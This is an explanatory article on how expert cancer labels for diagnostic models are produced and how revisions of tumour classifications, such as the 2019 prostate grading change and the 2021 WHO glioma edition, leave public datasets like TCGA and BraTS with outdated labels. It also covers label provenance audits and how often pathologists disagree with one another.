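# What a model learns from expert cancer labels when the classification is revised

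## How a cancer diagnosis becomes a training label

A diagnostic model in oncology is a computer program that takes information about a patient, most often a digital image of tissue, and returns a category, such as whether cancer is present, its type, or its grade. Developers train most of these models on past cases diagnosed by pathologists, doctors who identify disease by examining cells and tissue under a microscope. The category the pathologist assigned to a case is its expert label, and developers train the model to give the same answer.

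Cancer labels are less settled than they look in a spreadsheet. Pathologists disagree about borderline cases, committees revise the categories every few years, and some lesions that meet every written criterion for cancer would never have harmed the patient. A model that reproduces the labels well may have learned the habits of certain doctors, an outdated classification, or a real property of the disease. To find out which, we first need to know how the labels are made. Prostate biopsies are a good example because researchers have documented most of the steps between taking a biopsy and recording its label in a dataset.

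### From needle to dataset

A urologist takes several thin cores of tissue from the prostate. Laboratory staff fix the tissue in formalin, replace its water with molten wax, slice the hardened block into very thin sections and stain them (National Cancer Institute, *Pathology Reports*). *Direct three-dimensional segmentation of prostate glands with nnU-Net* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2024) reports that pathologists view only about 1% of each biopsy. Small lesions can lie in the tissue they don't view. *Atypical Small Acinar Proliferation* cites a review of 229 cases in which 13% of the atypical spots and 3% of the cancerous ones were missing from the first slide.

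A flat slice can also mislead the pathologist. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by gland shape, using the Gleason system, in which pattern 3 means well-formed glands and pattern 4 includes poorly formed or fused glands. Wang and colleagues point out that a well-formed gland can look poorly formed when cut at a tangent. The pathologist then records 3+4 where a three-dimensional view would have given 3+3, which may change the patient's treatment.

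The pathologist compares what is visible with the written criteria and writes a report. For prostate cancer, Gleason scores fall into five Grade Groups. A score of 3+3 is Grade Group 1, 3+4 is Grade Group 2, 4+3 is Grade Group 3, and the highest scores make up groups 4 and 5. The pathologist records the conclusion in the diagnosis section and often describes any doubt in the comments. According to the National Cancer Institute, the comments may list other possible diagnoses, findings that could change the usual diagnosis, and tests still pending. A dataset built from the diagnosis section alone omits the information in the comments.

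Many reports then go to a cancer registry, a public body that records the cancers in a region, where registrars turn the text into codes. A hedged diagnosis can become a definite code at this step. OSCaR, Oregon's state registry, counts a tumour as cancer if the pathologist wrote "favors", "probable" or "suspicious for". Registrars use a separate word list to code the tumour's type. In *Ambiguous and Definitive Terms for Determining Histology in the Solid Tumor Rules*, Harrison and Van Dyke explain the 2026 update of that list to registrars in SEER, the US national cancer registry programme. "Consistent with", "probable" and "most likely" are now definitive, while "likely" and "favors" remain ambiguous. A kidney tumour reported as "renal cell carcinoma consistent with clear cell renal cell carcinoma" now gets the clear-cell code. When a term is ambiguous, the registrar may code the subtype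 only if a physician has confirmed it or is treating the patient for it.

The update covers any diagnosis year the rules apply to, so one old report can yield two different codes depending on when a registrar reads it. SEER (2026) set a different rule for blood cancers, telling registrars to treat "consistent with" as definitive when deciding whether to report a case, but not to extend this to solid tumours. These rules are sensible for counting cancers, which is the purpose of registries, but a developer who downloads the codes can't tell a confident diagnosis from a hedged one.

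Registries also omit findings that have no field in their databases. One example is intraductal carcinoma, in which cancer cells grow inside the existing ducts of the prostate. It usually accompanies aggressive disease, yet registries around the world do not record it, according to van Leenders, van der Kwast and colleagues (2020) in *The 2019 International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) Consensus Conference on Grading*. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), which describes a classifier trained on Kentucky's registry data, attributes some of the errors in its labels to the tight deadlines staff face when categorising reports.

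Developers make the last choices. The PANDA challenge, a 2020 competition to grade prostate biopsies by computer, gave entrants 10,616 biopsies from two centres, one Dutch and one Swedish. In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) took the Dutch labels from routine hospital reports and the Swedish ones from a single specialist in urological pathology. Trained students read the Dutch reports and assigned one label to each slide, according to *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading of Histopathological Images*. So the same column of grades combines students' readings of routine reports with one specialist's judgement.

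Language models now do some of this reading. *One state, many questions* (2026) used one to extract data fields from free-text pathology reports, required a verbatim quotation for every value, and audited the result against a second model's extraction on 320 reports. These checks guard well against invented values, but they can't recover a pathologist's doubt if the table has no column for it.

Giving each slide a single label can omit much of what the slide contains. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied a public collection of breast slides, each labeled with its most severe lesion. Experts had also outlined individual lesions on 387 of the slides. Some of these lesions were atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that stops short of cancer. Only 39% of the slides with an outlined area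 of atypical ductal hyperplasia carried that label. One slide was labeled "ductal carcinoma in situ" (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) because of a single small focus, although it also had 37 outlined regions of three milder kinds.

Even then the label may not be final. Several of the top PANDA teams used software to flag biopsies whose grade differed sharply from their own model's prediction, then dropped or relabelled them, often in repeated rounds. Some of those grades were surely mistakes, but the software would also flag a rare variant or a case graded under a different rule.

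### What training does with the label

Supervised learning turns labelled cases into a model. The model contains many adjustable numbers, which it uses to compute a probability for every category from each training image. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and an algorithm shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Developers repeat this over the whole collection, usually many times, and then test the model on cases they held back.

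With the standard loss, the ideal model gives each category a probability equal to the share of similar-looking images that carry that label. If 70 of 100 nearly identical lesions are labeled "cancer", the ideal output is 0.7, whether the pathologists disagreed about every lesion or the definition changed after the seventieth. The patient's later history, the diagnostic criteria and the rest of the tissue affect training only through the label and through any trace of them visible in the image.

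Most models for tissue slides learn from one label per slide, which is called weak supervision. *Deep learning in cancer genomics and histopathology* notes that the label can be almost anything, including a genetic alteration or the patient's survival. In practice it is often a diagnosis, and Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues (2023) defend that choice in *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees*. Pathologists write diagnostic criteria for other pathologists, and include only features they expect a colleague to recognise. As long as doctors treat patients according to categories defined this way, there is no better source than a pathologist's diagnosis for whether a case belongs to one. This argument supports using diagnoses to teach a model whether a slide meets the criteria, but it doesn't establish whether the cases that meet them have anything else in common. Gonzalez and colleagues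 also observe that slides contain information pathologists cannot see, some of which helps to predict how patients fare, so a model can learn from more than the features listed in the criteria.

### Who writes the categories

The main reference for tumour types is the World Health Organization's Classification of Tumours (the Blue Books), which its cancer agency, IARC, publishes. An edition is one dated version of such a classification, and a revision is the change from one edition to the next. IARC's *Objective and historical perspective* lists six editions since 1967. The second took two decades to complete and the fourth took twelve years. Cree (2022) recalls in *The WHO Classification of Haematolymphoid Tumours* that readers the agency surveyed before the fifth edition called five years the longest tolerable wait. Cree, who headed the programme, changed who decides the classification.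 For the fourth edition, four series editors picked the volume editors, who picked the authors. For the fifth, pathology societies nominated the standing members of an editorial board, and the programme chose other experts largely by their recent publications.

The sixth edition is coming out one volume at a time, so the current classifications for different organs come from different editions. ICCR's *New WHO Classification for Breast Tumours online* (2026) announced a test version of the breast volume in April 2026, and IARC's *Publication of the WHO Classification of Tumours, 6th Edition, Volume 1* (2026) announced the printed volume on digestive tumours in July.

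The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) held consensus meetings on prostate cancer grading in 2005, 2014 and 2019. Van Leenders and colleagues report that in 2019, 93 participants voted to agree or disagree with 23 statements, each of which needed two thirds of the vote to be adopted. Under the 2014 guidance, pathologists left intraductal carcinoma out of the grade. In 2019, 76% voted to include it whenever invasive cancer is also present, so its cribriform (sieve-like) form now counts as pattern 4. Such biopsies that had been Grade Group 1 under the old rule moved to a higher group, although the tissue had not changed. Cases like these, which two editions place in different categories, are called affected cases.

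Two other organisations define stage, meaning how far a cancer has spread. The Union for International Cancer Control released the ninth edition of its staging system in July 2025 and recommended using it from January 2026 (UICC, 2025). The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) no longer publishes whole editions and instead replaces the rules for selected disease sites every year. The American College of Surgeons told clinicians in its *AJCC Version 9 Cancer Staging System* to stage salivary gland cancers by the new rules from 1 January 2026, but the matching templates for pathologists were not due until March, so reports written in between could still cite the old edition.

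### Why a label may not settle the case

The experts who read a case sometimes disagree. In a survey cited by van Leenders and colleagues, 39 specialists in urological pathology reviewed 38 photographs and reached only 43% consensus on a definite diagnosis of intraductal carcinoma. Having more experts read each case can at least show how much they disagree. Adamson and Welch propose making disagreement a separate category, as Riboldi (2020) reports in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*.

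In a definition shift, the correct label changes because the definition did, as when the WHO redrew the categories of glioma, a family of brain tumours, around genetic findings. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) separate such shifts from changes in the patients and changes in how hospitals measure them, and warn that models can become "time-locked" to outdated standards. Readers might all agree with one another under the old edition of the classification and again under the new one, so it helps to know which edition each reader used, but not to add more readers.

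Even when all the readers agree and use the current edition of the classification, the disease may be harmless. Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a disease that meets the definition but would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a usual false alarm because a second pathologist would confirm the finding. Overdiagnosis is the issue in the dispute over Grade Group 1, which some specialists want to stop calling cancer.

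Doctors can rarely identify an overdiagnosed patient. When they diagnose a cancer early, they cannot tell a harmless case from one that will progress, according to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, so they tend to treat both. If a surgeon then removes a tumour and the patient lives another twenty years, no one can tell whether the operation worked or the tumour was harmless. Overdiagnosis also depends on how long the patient would otherwise live. *Screening and overdiagnosis* counts a case found by screening as overdiagnosed only if the patient dies of something else before the cancer causes symptoms. The same growth could be overdiagnosed in a man of 85 with a failing heart and dangerous in a man of 55.

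Overdiagnosis is easier to estimate in a population than to identify in one patient. Suppose researchers assign 10,000 people to screening and 10,000 similar people to none, and follow both groups for life. If doctors find 400 cancers in the screened group and 320 in the other, about 80 were overdiagnosed, though nobody can say which 80 of the 400. The follow-up has to be long because screening also gives an early diagnosis to many cancers that would have surfaced later anyway. Real estimates often use such comparisons, according to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*. *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* re-examines one screening trial, the Mayo Lung Project, in which the screened group ended with 46 more cancers than the comparison group. Autopsies give a rougher idea of how much harmless disease there is to find. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography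 screening in Denmark* cites studies in which about 60% of men in their sixties had cancerous lesions in the prostate, against a 3% lifetime risk of dying of the disease.

### What the model might have learned

In a hypothetical prostate biopsy from a 74-year-old man, 60 per cent of the cancer consists of well-formed, separate glands. The rest is intraductal carcinoma, growing in a cribriform pattern inside the ducts. The tumour has lost PTEN, a gene that normally restrains growth. The man goes untreated and dies of heart failure five years later, without ever having had prostate symptoms. A model trained on expert labels might have learned any of five categories, which do not all classify this case the same way.

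| What the model learned | How it would treat the invented biopsy |
|---|---|
| The habits of particular readers | Grade Group 3, if the pathologist who graded most of the training slides tends to overestimate crowded growth and would put it above half |
| The written criteria of one edition | Grade Group 1 by the 2014 rule, Grade Group 2 by the 2019 rule |
| A biological state | With other tumours that have lost PTEN, whatever their grade |
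| Future harm | Harmless |
| A blend that matches none of these | Grade Group 1 or 2 depending on the scanner, if two hospitals with different scanners graded by different rules |

The entry for future harm overstates what a model could learn. Whether the cancer goes on to harm a man depends partly on his other health, such as the state of his heart, which an image of prostate tissue doesn't show. A model could therefore learn at most a risk of harm. The blend is listed last but deserves more suspicion than that suggests, because the two PANDA centres used different scanners as well as different sources of labels. Training rewards the use of any visible cue that helps to predict the label, including cues to where the slide came from.

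The candidates give compatible answers on most biopsies. Benign tissue is benign under any edition and to nearly any reader, and it does no harm. Widespread high-grade cancer is just as uncontroversial. If the candidates agree on 900 of 1,000 test cases, a model that follows any one of them perfectly will score at least 90% against any other, and the score alone cannot show which one it followed. Future harm probably differs from the other candidates on more than 10% of cases, because many small prostate cancers never cause symptoms. But when pathologists also supply the test answers, the score doesn't reflect that difference.

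A model can have a good summary score and still do very badly on the contested cases. Hernandez and colleagues trained models that sorted breast slides into benign, atypical and malignant about as well as published systems, with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 (1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance). On atypical ductal hyperplasia alone, the models' F1 score was 0.15 to 0.23 out of 1, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

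PANDA's measure penalized near misses even less. The selected algorithms averaged 0.931 against specialists' grades on the competition's own validation set, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between two grades, so calling a Grade Group 1 biopsy Grade Group 2 is penalized one twenty-fifth as much as calling benign tissue Grade Group 5. The invented biopsy moves by one group between the 2014 and 2019 rules. If such cases were few, a model could follow the wrong edition on all of them and its score would barely drop.

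## Trace each label to its edition and its evidence

Developers can rarely tell from a test score which edition a model followed, so they have to check the labels to find out. Label provenance is the record of who assigned a label, when, under which edition and from what evidence. Few public datasets include the whole record, so auditors reconstruct as much of it as they can, case by case, before anyone trains a model.

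### The audit

The auditor first dates each label to the day the pathologist made the diagnosis, which can be decades before the dataset appeared. *Reclassification of TCGA Diffuse Glioma Profiles* (Zakharova, Efimov and colleagues, 2022) uses The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of genetic and clinical data on 33 types of cancer. Its glioblastomas, a lethal kind of brain tumour, date from 1989 to 2011. The auditor also needs the date of each correction. *Exploring adult glioma through MRI* (Abbad Andaloussi, Maser and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of brain scans that its curators updated 14 times between 2018 and 2021. One update corrected a patient's tumour type, so two teams that downloaded the collection a year apart may have trained on different labels for that patient.

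Next, the auditor identifies the edition used for each label. If the source doesn't state it, the auditor has to infer it from the date and should record it as an inference. Dates are a weak guide because hospitals adopt new editions at different speeds and doctors keep using familiar terms.

The auditor then records whether the pathologist had only a stained slide, or also had antibody stains for particular proteins or genetic tests. A negative result is hard to interpret unless the record names the test. For example, one antibody that laboratories often use on brain tumours detects the most common mutation in the IDH1 gene but misses the rarer ones, so "no mutation found" is weaker evidence after that stain than after sequencing.

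Finally, the auditor marks whether the existing evidence is enough to classify the case under the current edition. *Impact of an evolving classification system on diffuse glioma repositories* (Satgunaseelan, Xian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of codes for brain tumours that would also work for other organs. The codes separate cases that are unchanged, cases that need only a new name, cases that need another test to settle the type, the grade or both, and cases that can't be classified even after a full set of tests. The "new name" code covers every case that existing results place in a current category, even if the tumour moves from one type to another.

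It also helps to note whether any tissue is left to test. For *Histological and molecular glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2023) sent 209 stored tumours from a Beijing hospital for sequencing, but only 78 had enough tissue and passed quality control.

### From the microscope to the genome

Gliomas are tumours of the brain's supporting cells, and before 2016 the WHO defined their types by appearance alone. *Applications of artificial intelligence in the analysis of histopathology images of gliomas* (Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2024) lists the old criteria. Oligodendrogliomas had round nuclei and cells that looked like fried eggs, while astrocytomas had more irregular nuclei. A tumour with astrocytoma features that also contained dead tissue (necrosis) or abnormal growth of small blood vessels was a glioblastoma.

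Two genetic findings changed this. An IDH mutation is a change in either of two genes, IDH1 and IDH2, that encode a metabolic enzyme. Patients whose gliomas have one tend to live longer. A 1p/19q codeletion is the loss of one arm of chromosome 1 together with one arm of chromosome 19. The 2016 edition brought both findings into the definitions, and the 2021 edition added more genetic criteria. For the main adult types it works roughly like this:

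- A glioma with an IDH mutation and a 1p/19q codeletion is an oligodendroglioma.
- A glioma with an IDH mutation but no codeletion is an "astrocytoma, IDH-mutant". It is grade 4, the highest grade, if the slide shows necrosis or abnormal vessels, or if the tumour has lost both copies of a stretch of DNA called CDKN2A/B.
- A glioma with no IDH mutation ("IDH-wildtype") and no mutation in the H3 histone genes is a glioblastoma if it shows necrosis, abnormal vessels or any one of three genetic changes. These are a mutation in the switch region of the TERT gene, extra copies of the EGFR gene, and a gain of chromosome 7 with a loss of chromosome 10.
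- Most of the rest belong to rarer types, several of them typical of children.

A tumour can therefore look mild under the microscope and still be a glioblastoma. Guo and colleagues had 63 tumours without an IDH mutation that counted as grade 2 or 3 under the old rules. On genetic findings alone, 45 became glioblastomas and the other 18 became paediatric types. The 45 didn't look much like classic glioblastomas. A typical one had 10% of its cells dividing, against 30% in the classic kind, and fewer of them took up contrast dye on a scan (79% against 95%). Median survival was 15.6 months against 11.4, a difference that could be due to chance in a group this size. A model that learns the current category from images has to give both kinds of tumour the same label, though they look rather different.

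### Five kinds of revision

What happens to an old label depends on what the committee changed.

Renaming a label does no harm if someone keeps a list that matches old names to new ones. The 2021 edition replaced Roman numerals for grades with Arabic ones, and "glioblastoma multiforme" became "glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype" for tumours already known to lack an IDH mutation. Software that doesn't apply the list may still treat two names as two classes, and researchers may count new names as new diagnoses. Ordóñez-Rubiano, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Reclassification of Diffuse Gliomas*, relabelled 68 gliomas from two hospitals in Bogotá and reported that the diagnosis changed in 51.5% of them (35 cases). Their table suggests that this total includes three astrocytomas that became "astrocytoma, IDH-mutant". Excluding those three leaves 32 cases, or 47%.

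When a committee moves a threshold, only the labels near it may become incorrect. Under the 2019 prostate rule, for example, an old Grade Group 1 label may no longer hold if the biopsy contained intraductal carcinoma, and a registry's data won't show whether it did. Sometimes a whole category is reclassified. Satgunaseelan and colleagues give the example of pilocytic astrocytoma, whose code in the international cancer coding system changed from malignant to borderline. One rule can convert those labels, but a dataset that sorts tumours into "malignant" and "other" would show a sudden drop in cancers.

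A merger is easy to apply to old labels, because both old categories map to the same new one. A split is harder, because the old label doesn't record the feature that now divides the group. The definition of glioblastoma changed in both ways in 2021. It lost the tumours with an IDH mutation, which became grade 4 astrocytomas, and gained the mild-looking tumours that Guo and colleagues describe. An old label of "glioblastoma" with no IDH result could now mean either of two diseases, and an old label of "astrocytoma, grade 2" could mean several.

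When a revision abolishes a category, its cases may have no single replacement label. Pathologists used to diagnose oligoastrocytoma when a tumour seemed to mix the features of astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma. According to Redlich and colleagues, it was a full category until 2016, then a fallback for cases without genetic tests, and was removed in 2021. Each old case now needs a new label, and only genetic results can show which one. Dropping the untested cases would make the task look easier than it is, because they are the tumours that pathologists found hardest to classify.

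The most disruptive revision changes the kind of evidence that defines the category. If the old label came from a slide and the new definition depends on a gene, the old label may well be right, but experts cannot confirm it by rereading the slide, however many take part. They need a genetic test result or tissue to test. The task also changes for a model that sees only the slide, because it must now guess a genetic result from its visible effects instead of applying visible criteria.

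One revision can combine several of these changes, and all of them can affect a single old label. The auditor therefore needs to work out the conversion separately for each pair of old and new categories, rather than once for the whole edition.

### What the public collections contain

Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues reviewed 28 public MRI datasets of adult glioma released up to May 2024, with scans of 5,515 patients. Only two, UCSF-PDGM and ReMIND, follow the 2021 edition. Few datasets specify an edition (seven according to the review's text, six according to its table note), so the reviewers inferred the edition for most of the others from publication dates. They believe most of the datasets follow the 2007 edition, which had no genetic criteria.

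The best-known scans come from BraTS, a series of competitions to outline brain tumours by computer. The adult set in the 2023 competition covers 1,470 patients and combines earlier BraTS releases with cases from TCGA and elsewhere. Its organisers don't publish each tumour's exact grade. The reviewers could recover a rough grade for 268 patients by tracing them to source datasets with "LGG" (low-grade glioma) or "HGG" (high-grade glioma) in their names. They expect models trained on BraTS to label grade 4 astrocytomas as glioblastomas. Because the collections overlap, one patient can appear in several of them, and can have two different diagnoses if someone has relabelled only one collection.

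These datasets often can't be relabelled because a single test result is missing. One collection of 159 low-grade gliomas records the 1p/19q status of every tumour but no IDH status, and the reviewers decline to give its cases a current diagnosis. This is stricter than necessary for tumours with the 1p/19q codeletion, since Redlich and colleagues point out that essentially all of them also have an IDH mutation. A developer could label those cases "probable oligodendroglioma" and record why. Tumours without the codeletion remain ambiguous. In the Erasmus Glioma Database, 291 of 774 patients have neither a 1p/19q nor an IDH result.

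The study by Satgunaseelan and colleagues shows most clearly how labels become outdated. They applied their codes to 707 gliomas in the Sydney Brain Tumour Bank, diagnosed between 1993 and August 2025, and to four widely used public collections. The table combines "unchanged" with "needs only a new name" because neither requires another test.

| Collection | Cases | No further test needed | Further tests needed, or still unclear |
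|---|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt (before 2007) | 444 | 0% | 100% |
| Sydney, 2007–2016 | 244 | 61% | 39% |
| Gravendeel (published 2009) | 278 | 37% | 63% |
| Sydney, 2016–2021 | 237 | 78% | 22% |
| Chinese Glioma Genome Atlas | 1,010 | 41% | 59% |
| TCGA | 1,047 | 84% | 16% |
| Sydney, after 2021 | 204 | 97% | 3% |

The 97% figure for the newest Sydney cases is an inference. The paper gives it as the highest share in any recent collection, and only those cases fit. The table omits the 22 Sydney cases from before 2007 because the paper doesn't give their shares separately, but all of their labels changed. Five tumours among the newest cases could not be classified even after sequencing and methylation profiling, a test of chemical marks on DNA.

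TCGA's place near the bottom is surprising. The Sydney team groups it with collections from 2016–2021, but pathologists made its diagnoses years earlier, and Zakharova and colleagues confirm that the pathologists used the 2000 and 2007 editions. Its labels hold up well because the project sequenced the tumours. The Chinese atlas is newer, but its labels hold up far worse because many of its tumours lack the tests that define glioblastoma. A label's date suggests which edition the pathologist used, but the evidence kept with the label determines whether it can be updated.

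That evidence need not be expensive. Between 2007 and 2016 the Sydney laboratory routinely stained tumours with the IDH1 antibody, and 89% of the tumours from that period have a result. Under the 2021 edition, a negative stain is enough to confirm a glioblastoma in a patient aged 55 or over whose tumour is away from the brain's midline and who has had no earlier low-grade glioma. The team could also reclassify 27 tumours from the same period using tests of the recurrent cancer. A recurrence is a safer guide to the original tumour's type than to its grade, because low-grade gliomas with an IDH mutation usually return in a more aggressive form.

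Two groups of tumours repeatedly failed to meet the current criteria: high-grade gliomas in patients under 55, which now require extra genetic tests, and grade 2 or 3 gliomas with an IDH mutation but no CDKN2A/B result. Because the missing labels are concentrated in these groups, a developer who keeps only cases with a complete current label will discard a disproportionate number of younger patients, and the model will learn less about the tumours they get.

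Cost also determines which labels get updated. Ordóñez-Rubiano and colleagues estimate that sequencing their 68 tumours would have cost about $25,000, against $11,250 for the antibody stains and single-gene tests they used instead. The cheaper testing was incomplete, because they treated every tumour with a negative IDH1 stain as having no IDH mutation and didn't test systematically for the chromosome 7 and 10 changes. Some of their 45 glioblastomas may therefore be astrocytomas with a rarer IDH mutation. A relabelled case needs its own provenance record because the new label can be wrong for different reasons from the old one.

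### The Cancer Genome Atlas, relabelled

Zakharova and colleagues started with 1,122 TCGA gliomas and excluded 75 that had no recorded microscopic diagnosis. Using the genetic data, they were able to classify 828 of the remaining 1,047 under the 2021 edition. Most of the other 219 lacked a necessary result, including 106 glioblastomas with unknown IDH status and 82 tumours without an IDH mutation that had no H3 result.

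The team could classify 828 of the 1,122 TCGA cases, including glioblastomas that stayed glioblastomas under a longer name. The paper's abstract describes the 828 as updated, but not all of their diagnoses changed. Ordóñez-Rubiano and colleagues also read 828 as the number of cases that could be classified, and describe reclassification as feasible in 73.8% of TCGA cases.

This removes an apparent conflict with the Sydney study, which found that 876 of the same 1,047 cases were unchanged or needed only a new name. Both studies counted the cases that existing data can classify, and their results are fairly close, at 79% and 84%. The gap of 48 cases probably arose because the two teams required different evidence. Zakharova and colleagues required an H3 result to confirm a glioblastoma, while the Sydney team considers H3 tests useful mainly in patients aged 50 or under. The Sydney team also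 criticises earlier attempts to relabel TCGA for ignoring H3, CDKN2A/B and the tumour's location. For Zakharova's study, this criticism seems fair only on location, since the methods section describes checks for H3 and CDKN2A/B.

Neither paper states how many tumours changed category, the number a developer would most want. Tumours in the abolished category, oligoastrocytoma, make up part of that number. Zakharova and colleagues count 114 of them among 457 lower-grade tumours with a known diagnosis, or 25%. Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues give 61% for the scans from TCGA's lower-grade set. The scans cover only some of the patients, so the two shares could differ, but a gap this large would require a very lopsided selection. Even if all 114 oligoastrocytomas had scans, a 61% share would mean that at most 73 of the other 343 tumours did. Zakharova's survival table lists 61 grade II oligoastrocytomas,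 so the 61% may be a misread count, and the 25% is the safer figure.

After relabelling the tumours, Zakharova and colleagues tested whether the new categories fit the biology better. An algorithm that was given no diagnoses grouped the tumours by gene activity (634 profiles) and separately by DNA methylation (601 profiles). The new labels matched these groups better than the old ones did. One gene-activity group consisted mainly of oligodendrogliomas and another mainly of astrocytomas with an IDH mutation, whereas both groups had a mix of old labels. But a third group contained every type, and some tumours with more than one sample had samples in two groups. Grade 4 astrocytomas with an IDH mutation clustered with the glioblastomas by gene activity but not by methylation.

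This is limited support for the new edition, because the new categories are themselves molecular and should match molecular groups better than categories based on slides would. TCGA was also central to developing the 2021 edition, so it is a poor independent test of it.

Survival doesn't have the first of these problems. The relabelling separated grade 4 astrocytomas with an IDH mutation from glioblastomas, whose label most of them had previously shared. Median survival was 38.7 months for patients with these astrocytomas and 14.0 months for those with glioblastoma. Before relabelling, the glioblastoma median was 13.9 months, so it barely changed. Across all pairs of categories, survival differed significantly in 12 of 21 before relabelling (57%) and 11 of 15 after it (73%). The percentage rose, but the new scheme has one fewer category and distinguishes one fewer pair. The comparison also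 leaves out the tumours that couldn't be relabelled. Grade 3 astrocytomas and grade 3 oligodendrogliomas remained indistinguishable by survival. In the much smaller Bogotá study, the old categories differed significantly in survival and the new ones did not, though 68 patients are too few to show that the new ones predict it worse.

The biomarker results are the most relevant to trained models. Earlier studies had found genes whose activity identified glioblastoma, and Zakharova and colleagues tested several of them against the old and new labels. CRNDE activity distinguished glioblastomas from lower-grade gliomas under the old labels, but under the new ones it became a marker of lower-grade tumours with an IDH mutation. FREM2, another supposed glioblastoma gene, became a weak marker for most comparisons, while SPRY1 still separated most of the main types. A four-gene score for predicting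 survival in glioblastoma lost most of its predictive value. One plausible reason is that the old glioblastoma group included tumours with an IDH mutation, and patients with those tumours live longer. A score that mainly detected those tumours would have seemed to predict survival within one disease, and would fail once the new labels removed them from the group.

The two analyses used the same gene measurements and differed only in their labels, which changed what the marker appeared to mean. An image model trained on the old labels could have the same problem, and its features would be hard to retest because nobody has named them.

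Other teams have relabelled TCGA themselves. For *Prognostic stratification of glioblastoma patients by unsupervised clustering of morphology patterns* (2024), a neuropathologist reclassified both of TCGA's glioma collections, moving some cases into glioblastoma and others out. For *Integrative bioinformatic and experimental analysis reveals prognostic and immunological roles of MEX3* (2026), researchers found that UCSC Xena, a site that redistributes TCGA data, didn't yet reflect the 2021 edition, so they reassigned the tumours.

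The conversion rules differ between teams. *Molecular and clinicopathological implications of PRAME expression in adult glioma* labelled tumours with no IDH mutation and no sign of glioblastoma "astrocytoma, not otherwise specified", while Guo and colleagues, who had more genetic results for their own patients, assigned such tumours to paediatric types. "TCGA with 2021 labels" can therefore refer to several datasets, and a developer who uses one should keep the conversion rules with it.

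### Which labels AI studies have used

Redlich and colleagues examined 83 studies that applied AI to glioma slides, found in a search that ended in March 2024. Three used the 2021 edition and two more relabelled TCGA to match it, so 5 of the 83 (6%) worked with current labels. Another three used the 2016 edition. The remaining 75 used older editions or didn't report which one they used. Some of these studies appeared before June 2021 and could not have used the 2021 edition, but their models are still out of date. TCGA was the only source of slides for 52 studies and one of several for another 15.

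Some of the resulting categories no longer exist. The journal version of the review lists a model by Chitnis and colleagues that sorts gliomas into five types, with an AUC of 0.969. Two of those types, "oligodendroglioma IDH-wildtype" and "glioblastoma IDH-mutant", are impossible under the 2021 definitions. A model by Hou and colleagues includes oligoastrocytoma among its six categories. If a hospital used either model today, it would sometimes return diagnoses that the hospital's pathologists could not put in a report.

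In a newer review, *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Classifying Molecular Markers in Adult-Type Gliomas*, Almaabreh, Al-Dafi and colleagues (2026) cover 22 studies published up to 2024, 15 of which used TCGA. They noted who established the correct answer in each study, but the edition is not among the items they list, so the count from March 2024 seems to be the latest. The studies in the newer review train models to predict the IDH mutation or the codeletion itself, which is an advantage because those test results keep their meaning when a committee revises the categories.

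### Relabelling by reading every case again

Where appearance still defines most categories, a team can update old labels by looking at the slides again. Burghout, Weijer and colleagues (2026), in *The SALV-Dataset Registry*, did this for 685 salivary gland tumours removed between 1999 and 2024, to build a dataset for AI. Sixteen specialists from twelve centres formed three teams. For most cases, one member of each team read the slides without seeing the original report and chose from the current WHO categories. When they disagreed or were unsure, the group discussed the case and could call for antibody stains or genetic tests. Genetic tests were done on 121 tumours, either at the original diagnosis or during the review.

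The final diagnosis differed from the original in 43 cases (6%), not counting tumours that had only been renamed. In 11 of them, the diagnosis changed from benign to malignant or the reverse. One patient's diagnosis changed from adenocarcinoma to benign striated duct adenoma after a test found an IDH2 mutation. The new diagnosis changed follow-up for nine patients, and the team informed them and their doctors.

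A change of 6% over 25 years is small next to the glioma figures, but the two measure different things. Some of the 43 tumours got a new label because the WHO had since recognised new types. More often, the specialists interpreted the same features differently from the original pathologist. Because the review changed both the edition and the reader, the total isn't enough to tell how much the revision contributed. Burghout and colleagues give the reason for each of the 43 changes in a supplement. A dataset needs that reason as a field beside the new label, so that developers can separate the tumours the WHO reclassified from those on which two pathologists would have disagreed under any edition.

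## Measure how far the experts disagree

Before developers blame a revision for a changed label, they need to know how often two pathologists disagree when they use the same edition. Researchers measure this in concordance studies, in which several pathologists read the same slides without seeing one another's answers.

### Most disagreement is in the middle

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists from eight US states for *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. Each read one slide from each of 60 breast biopsies, drawn from a pool of 240. Three specialists had already agreed on a diagnosis for every case, and 75% of the 6,900 readings matched that diagnosis.

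*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) is a similar study of melanocytic lesions, growths of the skin's pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. In it, 187 pathologists from ten states each read 48 biopsies, again from a pool of 240. They used an average of ten different terms per case, and for one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms. The researchers sorted the terms into five classes according to risk and suggested treatment.

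| Specialists' diagnosis | Readings that matched it |
|---|---|
| Breast: benign without atypia | 87% |
| Breast: atypia (abnormal growth short of cancer) | 48% |
| Breast: ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% |
| Breast: invasive cancer | 96% |
| Skin class I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% |
| Skin class II: moderately abnormal mole | 25% |
| Skin class III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma still confined to the surface layer | 40% |
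| Skin class IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43% |
| Skin class V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% |

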